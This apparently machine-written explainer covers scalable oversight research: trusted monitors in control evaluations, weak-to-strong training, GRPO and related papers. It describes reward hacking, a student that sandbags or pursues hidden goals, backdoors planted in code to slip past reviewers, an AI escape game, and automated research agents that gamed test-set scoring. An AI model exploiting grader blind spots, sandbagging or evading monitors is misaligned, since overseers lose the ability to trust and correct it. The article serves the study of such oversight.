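# Weaker monitors of stronger AI agents, and what they show about weak training signals

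## Two research settings in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one

A language model learns from large amounts of text how to produce text, including computer code. Developers often refine these models using feedback from people who rate their answers. This works as long as those people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers would not be able to reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

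Another model can take over some of the checking, since it reads faster than a person and costs less. But the model whose work needs checking is often the most capable one available, and a fault that spoils its work may also spoil its judgement of that work. Researchers have therefore studied overseers that are less capable than the models they oversee. This research is part of scalable oversight, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. The paper also reports that AI developers already use AI internally to automate safety evaluation and oversight.

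Researchers study weak models overseeing strong ones in two settings. Control evaluations test whether the weak model can catch the strong one doing harm, and weak-to-strong research tests whether it can train the strong one. The experiments look similar but measure different things, so a weak model can do well in one and poorly in the other. For example, a small model that catches most of a larger model's harmful actions may still be bad at grading the larger model in training.

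### Agents and their transcripts

Much of this research concerns agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on a computer along the way, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides a single agent into five parts: the language model, a memory, design patterns that structure its reasoning, tools, and guardrails that enforce safety rules. An ordinary program repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, and returns the results as context for the next call. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

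Suppose someone asks an agent to make a shop's search page load faster. The model writes a command to list the files, and the scaffolding runs it and returns the list as text. The model then opens a file, edits a database query, runs the tests, reads an error message, edits again, and writes a short report for the user. The transcript is the written record of the instructions, each command, each result and the closing report. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call it a trajectory.

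Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a transcript may include. An overseer can't assume that this text shows how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave a logical argument as the basis for an answer when they had relied on a hint they should not have used.

### A trusted monitor and an untrusted agent

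In this literature, a monitor is a model that reads an agent's output or actions and scores how suspicious they are. Monitoring is routine among companies that deploy AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe how these companies watch inputs, outputs, chains of thought and internal computations, and respond to warning signs by logging the event, filtering the content or shutting the system down. Most of this effort guards against accidents and malicious users.

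Control research adds the harsher assumption that the strong model may be working against the people who run it. Researchers call such a model an untrusted agent when it acts in an environment. They call the overseer a trusted model because they assume it does not work against them. A trusted monitor's judgements may still be poor, and it may well miss things because it does not understand what it is reading. The trust also rests partly on assumption. Casper and colleagues refer to "relatively trusted weaker systems" and count the unverified alignment of overseer AIs among the core gaps in the field.

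A control evaluation tests whether oversight would still work if the strong model were trying to do harm. The experimenters collect actions or whole transcripts from the strong model, some harmless and some containing a known bad act. The monitor gives each item a suspicion score without being told which items are bad. The experimenters then pick a threshold and flag every item that scores above it.

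Two numbers describe the outcome. The detection rate (or "true positive rate") is the share of bad actions that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate (or "false positive rate") is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Neither means much alone, because lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. A monitor that flags every action has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

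Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold loosens. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad action gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two bad actions score 90 and 40, and three harmless ones score 60, 20 and 10, the bad action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that scores at random gets about 0.5.

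One weakness of the area under the ROC curve as a measure of safety is that it averages over every threshold, including impractical ones at which the monitor would flag half of all harmless work. Two monitors with the same area can have quite different detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is closer to what a busy team could tolerate. A detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate is therefore usually more informative.

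Even a respectable pair of rates can mislead when bad actions are rare. Take 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and a monitor with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

- Of the 10 bad actions, the monitor flags 8 and misses 2.
- Of the 990 harmless actions, it flags 5 per cent, which is about 50.

The monitor will raise about 58 flags, and only 8 of them, roughly one in seven, will point to bad actions. Most are false alarms because harmless actions far outnumber bad ones. On a test set of 500 bad and 500 harmless actions, the same monitor would catch 400 bad actions and raise 25 false alarms, so 94 per cent of its flags would be right. Evaluations often use a nearly even mix because rare events make estimates noisy, so to apply a result to real use, a reader has to redo this calculation with the proportion of bad actions expected there.

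Plain accuracy is even more misleading. The monitor in the example judges about 948 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but a monitor that never flags anything would judge 990 correctly. Researchers therefore seldom rely on accuracy. They report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, or subtract the second from the first to get Youden's index (0.75 in this example).

Whether the monitor is good enough depends on what happens when it flags an action. If a person has time to review all 58 flagged actions, the monitor is quite useful, because the reviewer will find 8 of the 10 bad actions, compared with fewer than one on average when reviewing 58 actions at random. If each flag shuts the agent down, 50 needless interruptions per 1,000 actions may be more than anyone will tolerate.

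### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In weak-to-strong research, the weak model's judgements become training data for the strong model. Burns and colleagues, whose experiments gave this line of work its name, train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They compare the result with the weak model and with a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels. Other researchers replace the labels with rewards or written critiques. In every version, the researchers measure how good the strong model becomes, and treat the weak supervisor's accuracy as part of the input rather than the result.

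A student model can end up better than the weaker model that teaches it. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model has already picked up most of the relevant skill from its original training on text, so the weak supervisor only needs to indicate which task to apply it to. On this view, labels that are wrong fairly often might still be good enough. It is just as conceivable that the student would learn to copy its teacher's errors, since training rewards it for reproducing the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues also note that a weak model's errors are harder to deal with than evenly scattered noise because they depend on the particular example. A weak labeller tends to fail on certain kinds of case, and a capable student can learn what those kinds are.

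When the weak model's judgement takes the form of a score, developers use reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues define it as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task. The attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another model's judgement.

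A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train its reasoning models. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

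Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a weak model gives four attempts the scores 9, 7, 4 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.12, so the advantages are about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. *COPO* (2025) describes the update as making attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model limit how far the policy moves. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the same formula to whole agent trajectories, so each run gets one number for everything the agent did.

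The formula only compares scores within the group, so a weak grader that scores every attempt two points too low does no damage. Scores of 7, 5, 2 and 2 give the same advantages as 9, 7, 4 and 4. But if the grader cannot tell the attempts apart and scores them all equally, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) covers the related case in which the attempts are too alike and learning stagnates.

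Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one. Scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give the top attempt an advantage of about 1.73, and so do scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 6. A tenth of a point of noise from a weak grader can therefore push the policy as hard as the difference between complete success and complete failure. Some later variants leave the division out. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions one, Dr. GRPO, whose designers removed it to reduce bias.

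### What the settings share

Both settings need a real gap in capability between the overseer and the model it oversees. In both, the experimenters also know the right answers, which they need to compute a detection rate or tell whether the student has improved, but they keep these answers from the overseer. Burns and colleagues point out that there will be no ground truth for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and that they allow themselves access to it for scientific and evaluation purposes. In both kinds of experiment, today's weak models stand in for whoever has to supervise systems that are stronger than any available check.

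The size of the "gap" between two models depends on which ability is compared, because a model can be far behind at doing a task and much closer at spotting trouble in it. If the agent that speeds up the search page also copied the customers' passwords to an outside server, a weak monitor might flag that command, and so succeed as a monitor, without any idea of how to optimise a database query.

If the same monitor grades four harmless attempts at the task, it finds nothing suspicious and gives all four the same low score, even though one makes the search page ten times faster and another makes it slower. Because the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about making the page fast. A monitor can therefore achieve a high detection rate using skills that have little to do with judging quality, and the result of a control evaluation does not by itself show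 which skills it used.

### Intent, and learning from the verdict

The settings differ in what researchers assume about the strong model. In a control evaluation, they assume that it may misbehave on purpose, so its bad actions will not be a fair sample of possible bad actions and may cluster where the monitor is weakest. Weak-to-strong experiments usually make no such assumption. The strong model, called the student, makes ordinary mistakes where a task exceeds its ability. In this respect, control seems to be the harder test, and one might expect any monitor that passes it to work well as a teacher.

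The two settings differ in how the verdict is used. In a typical control evaluation, the experimenters count the monitor's flags, but the agent's weights do not change. In training, each verdict changes the policy, and the changed policy produces the next batch of attempts for the same grader. The update rule favours whatever scored well, so if some feature of an answer earns undeserved reward, attempts with that feature become more common, even if the model has no hostile intent. After enough rounds, the attempts may cluster around the grader's blind spots, much as a deliberate adversary's would.

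Rare blind spots matter because training involves grading so many attempts. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. An evaluation with a few hundred transcripts would probably miss a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 attempts. In a run of that length, the flaw would come up about 500 times even at a constant rate, and reward would increase the rate.

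When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. It did use such models for general questions in a later training stage, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps to avoid reward hacking. The reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, so reward hacking does not require a small, weak grader.

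Casper and colleagues warn that using monitor outputs as an optimisation signal when developing a system also risks making the monitors less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this made the chain of thought a less reliable guide. A detection rate measured before training describes the monitor's performance on the untrained policy and may not still hold after a thousand updates.

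### Low stakes and high stakes

The settings also differ in which failures count. In the essay *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A coding assistant that writes a clumsy function now and then is a low-stakes case. If it gets worse on some new kind of task, its developers notice, gather examples and retrain it, and little is lost in the meantime.

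Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before training can catch up with new data, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. With ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, and leaving constant factors aside, the bound is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, which is a tenth of the worst possible total. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or one hundredth. Christiano concedes that the standard proof of such a bound covers only convex problems, which excludes neural networks, and he relies on heuristic arguments for the rest.

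If the bound does hold, what remains in a low-stakes setting is to find a good objective, meaning a reward that favours the right behaviour on the cases that actually come up. Weak-to-strong research works on that problem. But this approach fails if ρ is enormous. An agent that deletes a hospital's records or gets hold of its own training process does harm that later retraining can't undo, however good its average performance is. Christiano calls this other part of the problem "handling catastrophes", and "high-stakes" is the natural counterpart to his term "low-stakes". Control evaluations mostly focus on failures of this kind. They can also support the low-stakes assumption, since a monitor that blocks irreversible actions leaves training to deal with the tolerable ones. But control corresponds only loosely to high stakes. A model could deliberately do slightly poor work for months, and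 Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which humans understand.

The monitor from the earlier example looks quite different under the two standards. On 1,000 actions, it made about 52 errors, with 2 misses and 50 false alarms. If each of the 10 bad actions could do irreversible harm, the 2 misses matter most. Assuming that the monitor catches each bad action independently with a probability of 80 per cent, its chance of catching all 10 is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power). If the same verdicts serve as a training signal for everyday work, the 2 misses have little effect at first, and nearly all the error lies in the 50 harmless actions that the policy would learn to avoid. The misses can matter more later, because training on these verdicts leaves some bad actions unpunished and may make them more common.

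## Weak labels and weak demonstrations for a stronger model

In 2023, Burns and colleagues devised an experiment that anyone with two models can run to test whether a weak model can teach a stronger one. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family (trained them further on a narrower task) using labels from smaller models in the same family. Pretraining the largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

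### Three training runs and one ratio

The researchers fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. They then use its predictions on new examples as weak labels to fine-tune a large model, the strong student. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which estimates what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

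Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the ceiling model 90 per cent and the student 75 per cent. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60 per cent, for a PGR of 0. The ratio becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling model 64, a one-point error in measuring the student's score changes the PGR by 0.25.

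### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 per cent when student and supervisor were close in size, but they recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered a smaller share from the same supervisor. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent.

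The reward-modelling result matters most for whether a good monitor would make a good teacher, because a reward model scores a policy's answers during reinforcement learning, and a weak monitor would do the same if developers trained on its verdicts. The 10 per cent figure covers only the easy part of that job. Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons and did not train a policy against it, so nothing in the experiment pushed answers towards the reward model's mistakes. They list that test as future work, along with explaining why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

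Extra training steps closed some of the gap. First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, ignoring which answers people preferred, raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Bootstrapping, in which a weak model teaches a slightly stronger one, which then teaches a stronger one still, helped considerably in chess but not at all in reward modelling.

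### Latent knowledge and copied errors

One test by Burns and colleagues supports their view that weak labels mainly draw out what the student model has already learned. They used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe averaged 72 per cent accuracy on the large models before fine-tuning, and the same kind of probe averaged 78 per cent after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answer easier to extract from the models' activations.

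But students also copy their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Students also agreed with their supervisors on more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have shared some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, both make the same mistake on at least 10 per cent. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Part of the student's gain over its supervisor therefore depends on stopping training early enough.

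Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but this may not hold when humans supervise future models. A small model's mistakes are probably an unusual thing for a large model to predict, whereas a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing could be very good at predicting a human supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss to discourage the student from copying the weak labels. A loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise. The ordinary loss penalises the student for departing from the weak label, and the added term rewards it for being confident in its own prediction, even where the two disagree. If the weak model labels a film review as positive with little confidence, and the student strongly favours negative, the ordinary loss pushes the student towards "positive", while the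 added term lets it keep its own prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their confident disagreements were less often right.

### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

A high PGR indicates how many errors remain but not where they are. A student could be right wherever its supervisor can check and wrong elsewhere, and a supervisor relying on its own knowledge would not detect the errors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception and claim to have found it in almost every setting they tried.

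In one experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, the student, to pick the answer that people had marked as less harmful from each pair. A model "knows" a case if a version of it trained on correct labels gives the less harmful answer a probability of at least 0.75. Each student was trained twice, once on the weak labels alone and once with a competing objective added. The new errors are the cases that the student got right the first time and wrong the second. The deception score is the share of these errors that fall on cases the strong model knows and the weak one does not. If the competing objective causes 100 new errors and 40 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.4.

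In the reward-modelling experiments, which used GPT-2 and OPT models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when the student received only the weak model's preferred answer, not its probabilities.

The results are real enough, but "deception" is a strong word for them. In one version of the experiment, the competing objective directly rewards the student for harmful predictions. Once the student's probability *M* for the harmless answer drops below 0.5, an extra term pulls it towards zero with a force of 0.5*M*, while the ordinary loss pulls it towards the weak model's probability *q* with a force of *q* − *M*. These forces balance at *M* = *q*/1.5, which is below 0.5 whenever *q* is below 0.75. If the weak model is fairly sure,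 with *q* = 0.9, the balance point would be 0.6, so the student climbs back above 0.5 and recovers the right answer. With *q* = 0.6, it gets stuck at 0.4 and stays wrong.

That turning point of 0.75 is also the threshold below which a case counts as unknown to the weak model. On the training examples, the loss function alone is therefore enough to put the student's errors where the weak model's confidence is low, even if the student has not learned which cases are known to the weak model. However, the calculation treats each example in isolation, while the score comes from separate test examples, and Yang and colleagues report similar patterns at other thresholds.

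The other version is harder to dismiss, because positive scores still appeared when the competing objective was ordinary training on 4,000 comparisons of helpfulness, with no reward for harm. One simple explanation is that weak supervision constrains the student least where the weak model is unsure or wrong, so any other pressure will prevail there first. This would also explain why the deception score did not improve when Yang and colleagues kept only the labels that were both correct and confident. That filter removes all supervision from the cases the weak model doesn't know, so nothing constrains the student there. Yang and colleagues found the result puzzling, and suspect instead that strong models have some deeper way of inferring what their teachers know.

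Yang and colleagues note that the score rises faster than the share of test cases that only the strong model knows, and they take this as evidence of a growing tendency to deceive. But the score could rise faster even if the student's tendencies did not change. If the weak model does not know half the test cases, and the new errors fall evenly across only those cases, then each extra percentage point of cases known only to the strong model adds two points to the score. Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without any competing objective, but concede that they could not separate it from the effect of wrong labels.

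The experiment provides fairly good evidence that a second training objective can push errors into the supervisor's blind spots, but very little evidence that the student intends this. Even without intent, this is a problem for anyone who plans to use a weak model as a grader, because real training nearly always combines several objectives.

### Weak demonstrations for agents

A label on a single question provides little supervision for an agent, whose work consists of many dependent steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had the weak model supply whole trajectories, including failed ones. Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B as the weak model and Llama-2-13B as the strong one in three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, in ScienceWorld it carries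 out school-level science experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household chores described in text.

They first trained the weak model on expert demonstrations and had it attempt each task several times. Then they merged the attempts into a tree. Attempts that begin with the same actions in similar situations share a branch, and the tree forks where they diverge. Suppose two WebShop attempts enter the same search and open the same results page, but one then picks a product within the budget and the other picks one that costs too much. The fork isolates the choice that mattered, whereas two unrelated attempts would also differ in dozens of other ways.

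Ye and colleagues used the tree in two ways. "Tree DPO" turns each informative fork into a pair, a better continuation and a worse one, and trains the strong model to make the better one more likely. (DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a way of training on such pairs without a separate reward model.) The other method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play board games, to find the best path through the tree. At each fork, the search picks the branch with the highest value of

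$$\frac{r}{c} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c}}$$

where *r* is the total reward from earlier visits to the branch, *c* is the number of those visits, *C* is the number of visits overall and γ sets how much to favour neglected branches. The left-hand term favours branches that have done well so far, and the right-hand term favours those the search has rarely tried. The strong model then learns to imitate the best path, which may combine pieces of several weak attempts.

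The average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, demonstrations plus preferences among its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong model, weak attempts, Tree DPO | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
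| Strong model, weak attempts, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling: strong model, expert attempts preferred over its own | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Measured against that ceiling, tree search has a PGR of about 0.88 on WebShop, 1.08 on ScienceWorld and 0.89 on AlfWorld. More surprisingly, preferences drawn from the weak model's attempts worked at least as well as preferences drawn from the strong model's own attempts, though the margin on ScienceWorld was narrow. The tree accounts for part of the gain. In a separate test on AlfWorld with Llama-3-8B as the strong model, random pairs of weak attempts raised the average reward from 59.7 to 60.4, while Tree DPO raised it to 61.9 and tree search to 65.7. No run applied the same tree search to the strong model's own attempts, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain depends on the attempts being weak.

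The weak model also only produced the attempts, and the environment scored each one by checking whether the agent had bought a suitable product or finished the chore. This approach is useful for tasks with a reliable outside check, but a weak monitor is most needed for tasks without one. Ye and colleagues accept that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong one through its demonstrations, but they did not test this.

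### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

Training a model to imitate a weaker one directly is a poor idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Its teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 51.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Training the student to match the teacher's predictions lowered its score to about 50 per cent.

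But the teacher had scored only 28.5 before its reinforcement learning, so that training had clearly changed something for the better. Feng and colleagues transfer the change and leave the rest behind. The student writes its own solutions, and at each step the method compares how likely each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) is under the small model before and after its training:

$$\text{reward(token)} = \log p_{\text{after}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(\text{token})$$

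A token scores about +0.69 if reinforcement learning raised its probability in the small model from 0.1 to 0.2, and about −0.69 if it lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.15. A token that the small model already rated as likely scores zero if its probability did not change.

The change in an answer's log-probability between the two versions of the small model can be called a reward because it reflects the reward used in training. If reinforcement learning includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant, where *r* is the answer's reward. The change in log-probability is therefore *r*/β minus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. This is exact only if training reached the optimum, which real training won't quite do.

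With this signal, two students that started ahead of the teacher improved: the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7 to 63.1, and a 4-billion-parameter student from a different model family rose from 72.5 to 77.6. The paper's headline result is a rise from 48.3 to 58.3, but that student started slightly behind the teacher, so the result is weaker evidence about weak-to-strong teaching. The method also saves compute. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one, while the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change gave better results than training the large one directly.

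But the signal is useful only within a limited range. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average reward sometimes went with worse accuracy, and that training on solutions of up to 6,000 tokens gave lower scores than stopping at 2,000 (45.6 against 48.8). They suspect that late in a long solution the student writes text unlike anything the small model would write, and that the difference between the small model's two versions is then large but meaningless. They therefore penalise the student for drifting too far from its starting point. Rewards from weak models may generally need a similar constraint.

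Related methods have appeared quickly. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between the predictions of a better and a worse weak model to the student's starting predictions. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) gives more weight to changes that go in the same direction in the earlier and later parts of the small model's training. As with the agents, though, the judgement came from outside the small model, which in Feng and colleagues' work had learned from answers that a program could check.

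### Automated search for better methods

The poor result on preferences looks less final after *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The main task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer, with a weak model of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined agent time, which cost about $18,000.

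Many of the successful methods use the strong model to decide which weak labels to trust. One estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong from the weak model's confidence and the untrained strong model's prediction. It replaces the label with a compromise between the weak label and that prediction, trains the student, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions, reaching 0.78. Another keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model groups similar texts, and reached 0.75. These methods share the idea behind the confidence loss, which is to let the student's predictions override the weak labels when there is good reason to.

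The figure of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test set. Wen and colleagues say this in effect made it a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says the team caught and disqualified those entries.

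Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter about double the result of the human-tuned methods. A method that relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions reached 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance on code, where those predictions were much poorer. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had reached 0.78. They attribute the small gain to the way they extracted the strong model's preferences, since they tried only a very simple one.

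It therefore seems likely that much of the gap on preference data can be recovered, at least between small models and with methods tuned to the data. It remains as unclear as it was in 2023 whether a reward model trained this way would remain reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

### Students without aims of their own

The errors that Yang and colleagues call deceptive come from a second objective that the experimenters added. None of these experiments included a student that might be working against its supervisor, for instance by deliberately underperforming or by fitting the weak labels while pursuing another goal in cases the labels didn't cover.

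Such a student would especially undermine the most successful methods. The confidence loss and many of the agents' methods give weight to the strong model's own prediction when it conflicts with the weak label. This works if the strong model disagrees because the label is wrong, but it could also disagree because it is pursuing a different outcome, and the weak labels are not enough to distinguish the two cases. PGR has a similar problem, since the strong ceiling measures the large model's ability only if that model is trying to do well.

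## Planted flaws in code: a weaker reviewer and a stronger author

Researchers can instruct a strong model to work against its supervisor instead of waiting for it to do so on its own. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 language models and four games. In each game, an opponent pursues a goal that an overseer, usually a weaker model, tries to block. In the game closest to a control evaluation, an author plants a backdoor in a program, and a reviewer decides whether the program contains one. A backdoor here is a hidden flaw that produces a wrong answer on a particular input.

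The games show how an overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. They do not measure how well the reviewer finds mistakes that nobody planted, which also affects whether it would be useful in training.

### Elo ratings as a measure of the gap

Burns and colleagues described the gap between their models by the computation spent on pretraining them. That says little about how two models would fare against each other. Engels and colleagues use Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their results. The overseer's expected share of wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

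$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, the overseer wins half of its games. If the opponent is 200 points ahead, the overseer wins about 24 per cent. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, it wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent.

Each model gets two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The researchers paired the models in both roles and chose the ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the actual ones. To measure general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. This is a rough proxy, since a model that people enjoy talking to may be mediocre at reviewing code. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some of the odd results among their weaker models.

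They then fit a curve to each role, with general ability *g* on one axis and the game rating *E* on the other. Below some level *g*<sub>1</sub>, a model cannot play the game properly and a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level *g*<sub>2</sub>, it plays as well as anyone can. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

$$E(g) = E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1)$$

Ratings in a simple counting game went through all three stretches. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings levelled off once the models had found the perfect strategy. Where the data had no plateau, the researchers fitted a straight line.

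The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. The intercept is the line's starting height. If the reviewer's line starts higher than the author's, reviewers have the advantage when both players are weak, and if the author's line is steeper, that advantage shrinks as both become more capable. If both lines had the same intercept and a slope of 0.5, a gap of 400 points in general ability would be a gap of 200 points in the game, and the overseer would win 24 per cent of the time rather than 9 per cent.

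### Results of the four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI system tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates what happens. Backdoor Code uses 225 programs written for competition-level problems.

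| Game | Overseer's curve | Opponent's curve | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate and Backdoor Code differ the most. In Debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters gained no advantage, presumably because a more persuasive model also argues better for the right answer. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the author far more than the reviewer.

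The success rates are less encouraging for debate than the curves are. A rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. The curves also favour the overseer in Wargames, but its success rate there is the lowest of the four, so it must start well behind.

All four rates are also extrapolations. The strongest model in the study, a version of GPT-4o, was only 274 points ahead of the weakest. Even the strongest authors won at most about half their rounds against the weakest reviewers.

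The scoring explains much of the steep curve for backdoor authors. An author could win a round only if its program still passed the original tests, gave a wrong answer on the chosen input and got past the reviewer. Authors often failed to produce a working backdoor even in five tries, and each such failure counted in the reviewer's favour. Engels and colleagues found that stronger authors produced working backdoors more often, but that reviewers were no more likely to miss a strong author's working backdoor than a weak author's.

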